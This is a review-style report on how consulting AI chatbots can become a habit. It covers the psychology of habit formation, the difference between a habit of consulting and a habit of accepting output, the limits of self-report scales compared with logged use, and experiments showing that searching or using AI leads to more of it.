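# Measuring when consulting an AI becomes a habit, and what that means for skills and oversight

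## Habit, reliance and dependence: the basic ideas

People usually start using a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude by choice, because a task looks hard and the chatbot seems worth a try. These chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to text. With repetition, people may start opening the chatbot without deciding to, whenever they see a blank page or a new message. Psychologists have long studied this kind of change in snacking, exercise and phone-checking, and researchers have recently begun to look for it in AI use. It matters for people's skills, because someone who no longer attempts a task first gets less practice at it. It also matters for human oversight, in which a person checks, corrects or stops what an AI system does, because oversight fails if the person no longer pays attention to the system.

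An analyst at an insurance company has a report to write in January, with messy data and a close deadline. She thinks for a minute about whether a chatbot would help, decides it would, asks for an outline, and discards half of it. This is deliberate use, which means consulting an AI after considering, even briefly, whether it is worth doing for the task at hand. By June she pastes every email into the chatbot for a summary before reading it, though many are only two lines long. She no longer asks herself whether a summary would help, and she could hardly judge that without knowing what the email says.

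*Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) divides thoughtful use of generative AI into reflection before, during and after the exchange. In January the analyst did some of each. In June she no longer reflects beforehand, but it is not yet clear whether she still thinks about the summary once she has it, or why she stopped deciding. She may have acquired a habit, or she may be following a rule she adopted in March because pasting everything was quicker on average.

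### How a habit forms

A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action, by which the cue prompts the action without a fresh decision. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is habit and how can it be used* that some psychologists apply the word to the behaviour itself and others to a tendency to act. They define habit as a process in which a cue triggers an impulse, and distinguish it from habitual behaviour, the action that follows if no stronger impulse gets in the way. Their example is a person who reaches for the phone at every notification. If that person is trying to cut down, the notification still triggers the impulse, but the person sometimes resists it. Likewise, on a day when her employer has forbidden staff to paste in client emails, the analyst may catch herself halfway through copying one, because she still has the habit even if she doesn't go on to paste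 the email.

Automaticity is the degree to which an action starts without intention, awareness or effort. The traditional list of its features, which *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building* repeats, also includes being hard to control. The same paper describes an action that fully has every feature as a hypothetical extreme. For complex habits in real life, one should expect only a reduced need for controlled thought.

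Repetition, a stable cue and a reward build the link between cue and action. For the analyst, the cue is a new email, the action is pasting it, and the reward is a tidy summary and the relief of not having to work out what the sender wants. *Pro-environmental habits* (Linder, Giusti and colleagues, 2021) describes how each repetition strengthens the association, until the context alone triggers an action that once served a chosen goal. The paper counts emotions, other people and the preceding action in a sequence as cues, so being stuck on a sentence could serve as a cue for opening a chatbot. People can also form a habit without wanting it. The paper notes that where there is no public transport, people can become habitual drivers whatever they would have preferred.

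*Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* (Stojanovic, Grund and Fries, 2022) points out that older definitions of habit, which rely on repetition, are circular: a person does something often because it is a habit, and it is a habit because the person does it often. Including automaticity and context in the definition avoids this problem. Context stability is how constant the place, time and preceding events are when a person repeats an action. Stojanovic and colleagues manipulated it in a study of 95 university students who were building a new study habit over six weeks. Some students kept to the same place and time of day, while others had to keep changing both, so that at least their last five places and times all differed. More stable contexts went with higher automaticity, and the same pattern appeared in 308 habits recorded by users of a habit-building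 app.

The evidence for the role of reward is weaker. McCloskey and Johnson (2019), in *Habits, Quick and Easy*, asked 459 American adults about 25 behaviours, from handwashing to texting while driving. Frequency, stable context and perceived reward were each associated with automaticity independently of the other two. However, the survey took place at a single time, so it cannot establish that reward came first. A stable context mattered less for simple behaviours, which is the more useful finding for judging AI use. McCloskey and Johnson contrast jogging, which may have one cue a day, with checking a phone, which the same person may do while making coffee, in the bathroom and at lunch. Each of those settings can become a cue. Pasting text into a chatbot is more like checking a phone than jogging, so doing it at the office, on the train and in bed is poor evidence that it is not a habit.

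The best-known measurement of how long the process takes comes from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, nearly all of them postgraduate students, to choose something healthy that they did not already do, such as eating fruit with lunch or running for fifteen minutes before dinner. The volunteers were to do it every day for 84 days, in response to a cue that came once a day. On a website they recorded whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt, which gave a score from 0 to 42. To each person's scores the researchers then fitted the curve

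y = a − b·e⁻ᶜˣ

Here y is automaticity on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c sets how quickly the score approaches the plateau. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. With the median values from the study (a = 35, b = 30, c = 0.042), the first day adds about 1.2 points and the sixtieth about 0.1.

Of the 82 volunteers who supplied enough data, 39 followed this curve closely. They took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of the plateau, with individual times ranging from 18 to 254 days. Times beyond 84 days are projections because the study ended then. Missing a single day had little effect. Scores fell by 0.29 points on average and recovered once the person resumed. Exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 65 for eating and 59 for drinking, but each group had only 10 to 15 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Those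 who did not fit the curve had mostly performed their chosen action less consistently.

These figures come from self-ratings by volunteers who wanted to form a habit. The analyst didn't set out to form hers, and her cue may occur forty times a day, so sixty-six days is not an estimate for AI use. The shape of the curve and the variation between people are more likely to apply. If they do, two colleagues who start using the same chatbot at the same time could stop consciously deciding whether to consult it months apart, and one or both might never stop.

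### Starting by habit, continuing with thought

Turning to a chatbot can be a habit even though the conversation itself is complicated, with people phrasing questions, reading answers, arguing and trying again. This is because an instigating habit prompts someone to start an activity, while an executing habit carries them through its steps. Gardner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a morning shower. One person may step into the shower because waking up prompts it, then wash with full attention. Another may decide to shower, then soap and rinse while thinking about something else. They argue that complexity is a feature of how an activity is carried out. It may slow the formation of an instigating habit, but it does not rule one out.

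So the analyst may open the chatbot automatically and then spend ten minutes carefully questioning it about a contract. Or she may think before deciding to consult it, then make the same request she always does.

Habit and intention often act together in daily life. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in the United Kingdom and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. By the participants' own accounts, habit had started 65% of the behaviours and helped to carry out 88%, while 76% were in line with what the person intended. At least 41% of the behaviours must therefore have been both started by habit and intended, which is possible because a person can want to do something without having decided to do it this time. Compared with other activities, exercise was more often started by habit but less often carried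 out by habit. One would expect the same pattern in long conversations with a chatbot if they became habitual.

Saunders and More (2024) tested this more directly in *Some habits are more work than others*. They followed 238 British adults for two weeks and asked which of 19 deliberate strategies, such as removing distractions or talking themselves into it, they had used for health behaviours they chose themselves. For simple actions such as flossing, people who started by habit used fewer strategies than those who did not. People used more strategies for more complex behaviours, even when they started by habit, and for the most complex ones the difference between the two groups disappeared. These strategies are for keeping oneself going, which is narrower than thinking about content. Still, visible effort during an activity is weak evidence of how it began, so someone who writes a long,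 careful prompt may still have turned to the AI out of habit.

### Consulting and accepting

AI use needs a further distinction that showering and flossing don't, because the AI returns output that the person must then accept or reject. The habit of consulting is turning to the AI automatically when a task or difficulty appears. The habit of accepting is using or approving the AI's output automatically, without checking it. The cue for consulting is something like a new email or a hard paragraph, while the cue for accepting is an answer that looks finished.

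If the analyst pastes in each email without thinking, but then checks the summary against the original and corrects it, she has a habit of consulting but not of accepting. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 119 software professionals in 17 countries. About half said they often or very often turned to an LLM before documentation or colleagues, yet most would not put its code into a live product without human review. The survey measured how often people consulted an LLM, which they might have good reasons to do each time, so the answers are consistent with a habit of consulting but don't establish one. People may also overstate how much they review. Even so, the survey gives good reason not to treat a high rate of consulting as a high rate of blind acceptance.

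The opposite case is a habit of accepting AI advice without ever seeking it. Suppose a loan officer's software attaches an AI recommendation to every application. In the first week he reads each file before agreeing. By the third month he clicks to agree as soon as he sees a green "approve" label. His habit threatens human oversight more directly than the analyst's, because his click is supposed to be the check on the AI. The analyst's consulting habit first affects how much practice she gets at reading and summarising. It becomes a problem for oversight only if she also stops comparing the summaries with the emails.

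### Frequent use, trust, overreliance, dependence and offloading

Writers on heavy AI use often treat several other terms as near-synonyms of habit, but what each term describes can occur without habit, and habit can occur without it.

Frequent use is the easiest thing to confuse with habit because it is the easiest to count. A translator may run forty documents a week through an AI, which is frequent use, but still deliberately consider each time whether the system handles that kind of text well. Conversely, an employee who gets an expenses form once a month may hand it to a chatbot without thinking. Ersche, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Creature of Habit*, found a similar gap between routine and automaticity when they developed a questionnaire with 362 American adults. Liking regularity and acting on autopilot correlated at only 0.14, so either one accounts for about 2% of the variation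 in the other. Ten of their eleven automaticity items concern food, mostly snacking, so the correlation would probably differ for office work.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, in order to make reliance measurable. A lawyer may think that chatbots invent case law and still open one out of habit whenever she reaches an awkward clause. Her colleague may think highly of the same system but seldom use it because he enjoys drafting.

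Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output when one could have known better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it more broadly, as relying on LLMs beyond what their capabilities warrant. Under either definition, a person can overrely on a single occasion, without any habit. An example is a traveller who asks a chatbot about visa rules for the first time, after some thought, and follows a wrong answer with the embassy's page open in the next tab. If the analyst pastes in emails for a year and receives only accurate summaries, she has a habit but has not yet overrelied. Excessive trust can cause overreliance, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) names other causes, including plain mistakes and the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. De Souza Santos and colleagues use the word differently, counting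 a preference for the LLM over colleagues as a sign of overreliance. This report treats that preference as part of consulting, and as overreliance only where the person accepts an error.

Dependence is being unable, or feeling unable, to do without the AI. Someone who writes poorly in the local language and needs a chatbot for two letters a year to the tax office depends on it without having a habit, and may think carefully before each letter. People can also have a habit of consulting an AI that they could do without. Of the 119 software professionals, 35 said that losing LLMs would affect their work little or not at all, and one would go back to Google and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. If any of them habitually consulted LLMs, they expected to manage without them.

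People can feel unable to manage without AI even when they would in fact cope. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, collected accounts from 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 considered themselves dependent. One of the 74 felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Another said that AI was the first thing that came to mind when a question arose, which describes a habit but doesn't show whether that person could manage alone. Researchers who build scales divide dependence further. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) separates instrumental dependency, which concerns thinking and decisions, from relational dependency, in which the user treats the system as a social partner. If the analyst is dependent at all, the dependence is instrumental.

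Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. Most offloading is harmless, and much of it is deliberate. An accountant who opens a spreadsheet for a long column of figures, for example, has weighed the alternative and rejected it. But habitually consulting an AI may not reduce work at all. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,691 participants did short tasks, some as simple as adding 27 and 56. In the first experiment, participants could choose whether to use a chatbot. Those who used it saved no measurable time and reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale).

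Yu and colleagues offer an explanation for this wasteful use that doesn't require habit. In their second experiment, people expected the AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Someone who opens the chatbot because they expect to save most of a minute is making a decision based on bad information. The participants also used the AI on 57% of the harder tasks and 38% of the easier ones, so they kept some sensitivity to benefit, which is how far a person's rate of consulting changes with how much the AI would help. A strong habit should blunt that sensitivity, since the cue would prompt the action even when the benefit had gone. Wasteful use alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a habit from a mistaken estimate, and the two call for different remedies. Better information about the time saved should help a person who has misjudged it, but may do little for someone who acts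 out of habit.

### What "tacit" adds

Reliance is tacit when a person neither decides on it each time nor reliably notices or reports it. Some habits are not tacit, because the person has noticed them and can describe them. For example, *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who seek emotional support from AI, quotes a user who had been talking to a chatbot for six months and said that starting a conversation now "kind of happens automatically".

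People may notice the planned part of their behaviour and miss the habitual part, because planning demands conscious attention and habitual selection often proceeds without it. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* proposes this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Linder and colleagues report firmer evidence, from experiments outside AI, that people tend to describe their habits as intentional and supply reasons afterwards that suit their present goals. If asked in June why she pastes in her emails, the analyst will probably say, sincerely, that it saves time. That was a good account of what she did in January, but it may have nothing to do with what prompts her now.

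There is some direct evidence that AI users misjudge their own use. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. Fifty-two participants donated their chat histories, which contained about 140,000 prompts. They had under-reported how often they sought such verdicts, and many expressed surprise at the analysis of their records. Yu and colleagues found that one group predicted they would use AI for 33% of simple tasks, while another group actually used it for 47%. The gap is in the same direction, but because it compares the averages of two groups, it cannot identify any individual who was wrong about themselves.

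Both findings give reason to doubt a statement like "I only use it for the hard ones", but neither proves that the unreported use was automatic. People also forget deliberate choices, and they may be embarrassed to admit some of them. Even if the analyst is honest and the questionnaire is well worded, her answers may not reveal her habit. Her message history would show how many emails she pasted in, but not whether she paused before pasting any of them.

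## Questionnaires: can people report their own automatic use?

Psychologists usually measure habit by asking people about it. One of the most common questionnaires is the Self-Report Habit Index (SRHI), which Verplanken and Orbell published in 2003. Respondents see the start of a sentence, such as "Eating unhealthy snacks is something...", and rate twelve endings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average rating is their habit score. The endings cover how automatic the behaviour is, how often the person does it, and how much they see it as part of who they are (Gardner and Tang, 2013, *Reflecting on non-reflective action*).

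Four of the twelve endings make up a shorter scale, the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index (SRBAI). They describe doing something automatically, without thinking, or without having to remember to, and starting it before noticing.

A researcher adapting these items to AI has to choose the behaviour carefully. "Using AI is something I do without thinking" would be a poor item, because one person might take it to mean opening the chatbot and another to mean accepting its answer. Gardner and Tang had this problem with "commuting by public transport". Some respondents thought commuting began at home, some at the bus stop and some on the bus, so they gave different answers about whether they always did it in the same place. For the insurance analyst, a better item would be "Pasting a new email into the chatbot before I read it is something I do without thinking." Her habit of accepting,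 if she has one, needs a separate item, such as "Using the chatbot's summary without checking it against the email is something I do without thinking", because she might give the first a 6 and the second a 2.

The main alternative to the SRHI infers habit from the conditions in which habits tend to form, rather than asking about automaticity. Respondents rate how often they do something, and how often they do it in the same place, at the same time, in the same mood or in the same company, each from 1 to 4. Multiplying the frequency rating by one of the others gives a score from 1 to 16. If the analyst pasted in emails at her desk every morning, she would score 16 for place whether or not she stopped to decide each time. If she also did it on the train and in bed, her score would fall, even though her habit might be no weaker.

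### Automaticity, repetition and identity

Critics of the SRHI, notably Sniehotta and Presseau, argued that it mixes up automaticity, which makes an action a habit, with repetition, which precedes habit, and a sense that the action is "typically me", which may follow it. In *'The Habitual Use of the Self-report Habit Index'* (2012), Gardner, Abraham and colleagues conceded that identity is not a necessary part of habit, but defended measuring repetition for some purposes because it separates habits from other automatic actions. For example, someone who has resolved "if a contract arrives, I will run it through the chatbot" (an implementation intention) may do so automatically the first time. Researchers who want to exclude such cases have to ask about past repetition.

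Gardner and colleagues also accepted that the repetition items cause problems when a researcher wants to know how habit affects behaviour. People who do something often will agree that they do it often, which raises the correlation between the habit score and the behaviour even if automaticity contributes nothing. The translator who runs forty documents a week through an AI but considers each one first might give 7 to the three repetition items and the identity item, and 1 to the other eight. That translator would score 3.0 on the SRHI but 1.0 on the SRBAI. The shorter scale is therefore the better choice for following the analyst from January to June, and Gardner and colleagues suggested an automaticity-only scale for tracking how habits form.

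### Reporting what one did not notice

A more basic objection to both versions is that people may have nothing to report if an automatic action happens with little awareness. Defenders of the scales reply that people can work out afterwards that they acted automatically. A smoker who finds a lit cigarette in her hand and cannot recall lighting it can infer that she lit it without thinking. Similarly, the analyst may see a summary on her screen and realise that she never decided to ask for one. But she may have made a quick decision and forgotten it, or she may never think back on it. An SRBAI score records what people believe about their own automaticity, and those beliefs need checking.

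To examine how people arrive at their answers, Gardner and Tang had 20 students at a British university think aloud while answering 72 questions about snacking, commuting and drinking. Of the 1,440 responses, 150 (10.4%) revealed a problem, and 18 of the 20 students had at least one. The shorter scale was no less prone to problems than the longer one, with 32 problematic responses out of 320, but the number varied greatly between its items. The item about doing something "without thinking" caused a problem in 1 of 80 responses. The item about doing it without having to "consciously remember" caused problems in 15, partly because some students thought it asked whether they would recall the act later. Students who could not make sense of an item mostly chose the middle of the scale, so a score of 4 can reflect either a moderate habit or confusion about the item.

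Only a few students said that they could not tell whether they acted automatically. This gives self-reports some support, but thinking aloud reveals only the difficulties that people voice. A student who confidently but wrongly described an automatic act as deliberate would not have added to the 150 difficulties. Most of the students also had weak or moderate habits for the four behaviours, so the study provides little evidence about people with strong habits, who might be least likely to notice when they act automatically.

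In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) found that people can be confident but wrong about what causes their behaviour. They studied helping in an online experiment with 809 adults, and coffee drinking in the daily lives of 112 American students. In both studies, habit strength predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet participants mostly credited the inner states. The coffee drinkers rated fatigue as about twice as important as habit, according to USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site. Participants still made this error when rewarded for accuracy, and also made it when explaining other people's behaviour, so carelessness and vanity are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

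In *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower*, an article for general readers, Wood and Mazar point out that the amount of caffeine in a cup of coffee varies widely. This fits poorly with the idea that people drink coffee simply to wake up. The analyst's explanation that she pastes in emails to save time has a similar weakness, because she also pastes in two-line emails.

These findings cast the most doubt on answers to questions about reasons, such as "Why do you use a chatbot?" The SRBAI items concern how an action starts, which people may report correctly even when they are wrong about why they did it. A coffee drinker might wrongly give tiredness as her reason and still be right that she filled the kettle without thinking.

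### Habit scores and recorded use

Another way to check self-reports is to compare them with behaviour. *Quantifying digital habits* (2025) does this for 6,816 people and six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and Netflix. Participants completed the SRHI 12,899 times, each time about one app, and the researchers tracked app use over six weeks. The average score for Facebook was 4.88 out of 7, above established benchmarks for habits such as smoking. But the correlations between habit scores and actual use were only 0.28 to 0.32, so the scores accounted for about 8% to 10% of the variation in use. Past sessions and hours predicted future use at least 64% better than the SRHI did.

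This is a good reason to prefer logs for forecasting app use, but it is much weaker evidence about how to measure habit. Past use predicts future use whenever the causes of use persist, and habit is only one possible cause. If an employer requires a claims handler to run every letter through an AI, her use last month will predict her use next month almost perfectly, even if she thinks carefully about each letter. Conversely, a habit that someone acts on once a month barely affects total use.

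The low correlations may therefore mean either that people misjudge how automatic their behaviour is, or that automaticity and amount of use are different things. Total hours are an especially poor test, since someone can open YouTube by habit and then deliberately choose a two-hour lecture.

Three of the SRHI's items concern repetition, so scores should follow recorded use to some extent even if automaticity is unrelated to it. Correlations of about 0.3 therefore count against the self-reports, and suggest that people judge their own frequency badly or by different standards. One of Gardner and Tang's students remarked that drinking once a week is frequent for some people and infrequent for others. Sharpe (2026), in *Do You Think Before You Open Your Phone?*, a talk on the digital habits research, describes people as remarkably poor at estimating their own use.

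Researchers can reduce the memory problem by asking people during the day rather than weeks later. *Zooming in on Smartphone Habits* does this alongside phone logs from 889 German internet users. Researchers can also choose better questions. In *Do smartphone usage scales predict behavior?*, Ellis, Davidson and colleagues (2019) found that questionnaires treating smartphone use as habitual matched later behaviour better than those treating it as addictive. They still judged the existing scales unlikely to be sensitive enough to predict basic use accurately.

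### What the AI scales measure

Several questionnaires about AI use nevertheless borrow from research on addiction. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, adapted some items from scales of mobile phone addiction. Their 22-item scale, the AIDep-22, covers emotional dependence, difficulty working without AI, handing over one's thinking, and loss of control. They tested it on two samples of 400 students at one university. Only 15% of each sample used AI five or more times a week, so probably few of the students had a strong habit of consulting it.

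Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, instead based their 20-item GenAI Reliance Types Scale on theories of learning and writing, and gave it to 382 undergraduates at an American university. De Souza Santos and colleagues included 18 questions on dependence, overreliance and addiction-related behaviour in their survey of 119 software professionals, but did not intend them as a validated scale.

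The table sorts examples from all three by what they concern. The "habit" row contains the nearest items available.

| | Hossain and Nawmi | Wu and colleagues | de Souza Santos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Accepting output by default | Asking for answers without thinking first | Spending longer with LLMs than intended |
| Distress | Unease at starting to write without AI | Anxiety and frustration without AI | Restlessness or irritability without an LLM |
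| Trust | Rarely questioning accuracy | Letting AI decide rather than trusting oneself | Being comfortable with unreviewed code in live products |
| Frequency or extent | Using AI to outline, rephrase and summarise | Handing over almost all academic tasks | Putting LLMs before documentation or colleagues |

Even the items in the habit row are poor evidence of habit. A student who asks for answers "without thinking for myself first" hasn't thought about the problem but may have thought carefully about whether to ask, whereas the SRBAI's "without thinking" refers to the act itself. Accepting output by default could be a deliberate policy for unimportant assignments, and spending longer than intended concerns how a session continues rather than how it began.

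Wu and colleagues' first draft included a better item, about involuntarily using AI even when it was not necessary. After a review by five experts, they removed it because it overlapped with an item about being able to complete tasks without AI but being unable to resist using it. But the two items describe different experiences. To fail to resist an urge, a person has to notice it and want to stop. The analyst doesn't try to resist because she doesn't notice anything to resist. She could agree with the deleted item, at least after some reflection, and truthfully disagree with the one that remains.

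Hossain and Nawmi's scale averages four items on "dependent" reliance, so the score cannot distinguish an anxious student who checks everything from a calm one who checks less. The items cover accepting output by default, unease at starting without AI, light revision, and rarely questioning accuracy. A student who gives 7 to unease and 1 to everything else scores 2.5. A student who feels little unease but is slightly more inclined to accept what the AI produces, with ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, also scores 2.5.

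The same scale has four items on "deliberate use", such as setting objectives before each writing session and planning which sections to draft with AI. Students who scored high on these items also tended to score high on dependence, with a correlation of 0.41. This is most likely because both scores depend on how much a student uses AI. Someone who rarely uses it will disagree with items about planning AI sessions and with items about accepting AI text. A low score for deliberate use is therefore not evidence of automatic use.

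For one of the four planning items, students rate whether they avoid AI unless it serves objectives they have already set. This item fitted poorly with the other three, and Hossain and Nawmi recommend rewording it to describe using AI rather than avoiding it. That may make the scale more consistent, but it would remove the item closest to measuring sensitivity to benefit. Wu and colleagues deleted the closest item in their own set, which included a phrase about AI not being necessary.

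De Souza Santos and colleagues treated frequent thinking about LLMs, planning to use them more, and reflecting on past exchanges as signs of habitual use. Under this report's definition, these are closer to signs of deliberation. On most of their addiction-related questions, more than half of the respondents chose "often" or "very often", but few described any emotional reaction to being without an LLM in their written comments, and signs of lost control were rare. The written question was about an imaginary day without access, so the two sets of answers need not match exactly. Still, the ratings alone would give a more alarming picture than the respondents' descriptions of their work.

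Milton and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. The 74 young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots mostly disagreed with items from existing dependence scales. Their median answer was 2 out of 4 to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and 1 out of 5 to an item about being unable to bear losing access, the same as for everyone else. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions did not clearly differ in length. One wrote of asking AI for help immediately, before thinking about the solution. Items about distress would miss much of what these people meant by dependence, though their frequent use could still be deliberate.

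Milton and colleagues also collected accounts from people who knew someone they considered dependent. One described a person who paused during every conversation to look things up with AI. Observers may notice actions that the user overlooks, which makes them a useful second source. Mazar and Wood's results suggest relying on observers for what the person did, but not for why they did it.

None of the three questionnaires has an item that plainly covers turning to AI in response to a cue, without deciding to. Several items do mention an occasion for using it. One AIDep-22 item describes relying on AI when faced with an academic challenge instead of trying to think it through, but a student could agree with it after weighing up the AI's usefulness each time. De Souza Santos and colleagues ask about using LLMs to reduce uncertainty or helplessness when stuck at work, which could also be a deliberate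 choice. Another AIDep-22 item comes closer, describing a first instinct to hope for AI's help with a difficult problem, but it also includes feeling tense without that help. Someone who calmly opens a chatbot at every difficult problem can't answer it accurately. The analyst feels no distress, has never tried to cut down and has no strong opinion about the chatbot's accuracy, so she could score low on much of each questionnaire.

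### Reported and logged chatbot use

People can also misreport plain facts in questionnaires, such as how long their prompts are. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers from 24 people who had agreed to donate data with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their history. The two groups were similar in daily activity and minutes per session, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week.

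Similar group figures don't show that individuals estimate their use well, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Groups of 24 are also too small to rule out moderate differences. The result is therefore compatible with Sharpe's conclusion that people estimate their own app use poorly.

The survey and the logs differed much more on prompts. Paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey, while one-line prompts were about 42 points more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey, and the gaps were especially large for coding and translation. Some of this may reflect differences between the two groups, but Voncken plausibly suggests that people can easily overlook short, repeated or technical exchanges when they describe their use.

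If that is right, it creates a problem for measuring habit. Pasting in a two-line email or asking for the translation of one word takes seconds, and McCloskey and Johnson's findings on simple behaviours suggest that such acts can become automatic in many settings. People who forget these acts will rate "using ChatGPT" by the long, considered prompts they remember, and may report less automaticity than if they remembered everything. The forgotten prompts are not necessarily habitual, though, because a one-line prompt can also be a follow-up in a conversation that someone is thinking hard about. Naming the small act in the question, as the adapted items for the analyst do, may at least remind people of it.

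## Search engines: does looking things up lead to more looking up?

Experimenters can make people use a tool and then see what they do when they can choose, instead of asking them how they come to use it. Psychologists did this with Google years before chatbots became common. The best-known example is a set of three experiments by Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin, *Using the Internet to access information inflates future use of the Internet* (2017).

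InThinking's *Memory in the digital world*, a teaching page for psychology students, describes one of the three. The researchers randomly divided 60 undergraduates into three groups. One group used Google to answer eight difficult general-knowledge questions, another answered the same questions from memory, and a baseline group skipped this stage. Everyone then answered eight easy questions as fast as possible, with Google available but no instruction to use it. According to UC Santa Cruz's *the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling*, the difficult questions included who was king of England during the American Revolution, and the easy ones included the name for a baby goat.

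Students who had started with Google used it for 83% of the easy questions, compared with 63% in the memory group and 65% in the baseline group. On average, the earlier searches led a student to look up one or two more of the eight easy answers. The memory and baseline groups behaved almost identically, so the gap must come mainly from the Google group searching more, not from the memory group searching less after practice at remembering. The comparison also counts against the idea that hard questions drive people to Google by showing them how little they know, because the memory group faced hard questions too and searched no more than the baseline group, which had seen none.

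Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading* reports that the Google group also spent less time trying to remember before they searched, and that 30% of them did not try to answer even one easy question from memory. Searching quickly suggests automaticity more strongly than searching often does, since a person who weighs up whether to search will usually wait a moment to see if the answer comes to mind. But a student could have decided before the first easy question to google everything, and would then search just as quickly by following that rule.

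In another version, participants had to get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch to reach Google. The earlier searchers still searched more than the others. This is notable because convenience usually strongly influences whether people rely on their own memory. *The Digital Expansion of the Mind* (Marsh and Rajaram, 2018) cites a 1986 experiment in which people could either print texts or memorise them, and were more likely to print when it took one key press than when it took over a minute of typing commands. But the sofa result shows only that a gap between the two groups remained, and the slow device may have deterred both. It would be evidence of a habit only if the inconvenience deterred the earlier searchers less than the others.

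In *How Further Internet Use accelerates Future Internet Use*, Feldman (2017) tried to extend the experiment to high-school students and found no carry-over. This was a school project presented at a junior academy of science, so it is weak evidence against three published experiments.

### From one use to the next

A single session can't show a settled habit. Lally and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 66 days to approach their plateau, whereas Storm, Stone and Benjamin's students had made eight searches in a row. Some students may have kept using Google because the browser was already open, or because the experimenter had just told them to use it and so seemed to approve. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to bring people back days later, with the browser closed, and see whether they still searched when asked a question.

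The experiments are better evidence about how a habit could start. Habits form through repetition, and if each use makes the next one more likely, people will accumulate repetitions faster than they planned. The insurance analyst may have pasted a long, confusing email into the chatbot for a good reason, then pasted in the short one below it because she had just pasted in the long one.

Yu and colleagues used much the same design with a chatbot in the third of their 2026 experiments. They randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. In the first experiment, where nobody had been told which method to use, people used AI on 38% of easy tasks. This is consistent with assigned use raising the rate,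 although the two experiments differed in other ways. The carry-over also led people towards the slower option, since easy tasks in the second experiment took an average of 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 seconds without it.

However, participants who had just used the AI were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks would be quicker to do alone. Someone who opened the chatbot again may therefore have made a new decision based on a worse estimate of which way was quicker. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) provides evidence that beliefs about an AI carry over between different tasks. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy after one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate on the next. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no detectable effect on that expectation. If the analyst is impressed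 by a summary, she may expect good advice on a contract and ask for it, without having any habit of doing so.

Carry-over also occurs among people who did not initially want to use AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked participants whether they would rather share their feelings with a human or an AI, then assigned them to one or the other. Those who had preferred a human became more likely to choose AI for the future after a conversation with it, so an existing liking for AI can't explain the result. Those who had preferred AI became more likely to choose a human after talking to one. But the researchers measured these effects by asking people to choose, which prompts the deliberation that a habit would bypass.

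### Six days of search practice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines*, gave people much more practice. They recruited 40 university students, and 31 finished the study. The students spent more than an hour a day for six consecutive days searching online for answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, and earned up to 20 yuan a day depending on accuracy.

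Before and after the training, the students looked up and memorised the answers to 40 obscure questions, such as the age of the first animal sent into space. They then tried to recall the answers in a brain scanner. Wang and colleagues mixed in ten questions that the students had never seen, and later asked how strongly these had made them want to search. The average rating rose from 3.66 before the training to 4.48 after it. The paper reports a very large effect size of 1.68, but the rise is only about 0.6 of the standard deviation of the ratings, which is still sizeable.

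The change is hard to attribute to the training because the study had no comparison group that took both tests without being trained. By the second test, the students knew that unfamiliar questions would appear, and they may have guessed from six days of paid searching what the researchers were interested in. They also could not search while in the scanner, so the study measured a reported urge, not a change in behaviour. Since all of them already used search engines regularly, the training added a week to what may have been years of practice.

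After training, the scans showed more activity in two frontal brain areas involved in self-control. Wang and colleagues interpret this as extra effort to hold back a stronger urge. In one area, the increase was larger in students whose reported urge had grown more (a correlation of 0.49), but in the other the correlation was not statistically significant. Both areas are also active in many other tasks, so activity there is not proof of an urge to search. Even if the interpretation is right, it does not apply to the analyst, who pastes without holding back an urge.

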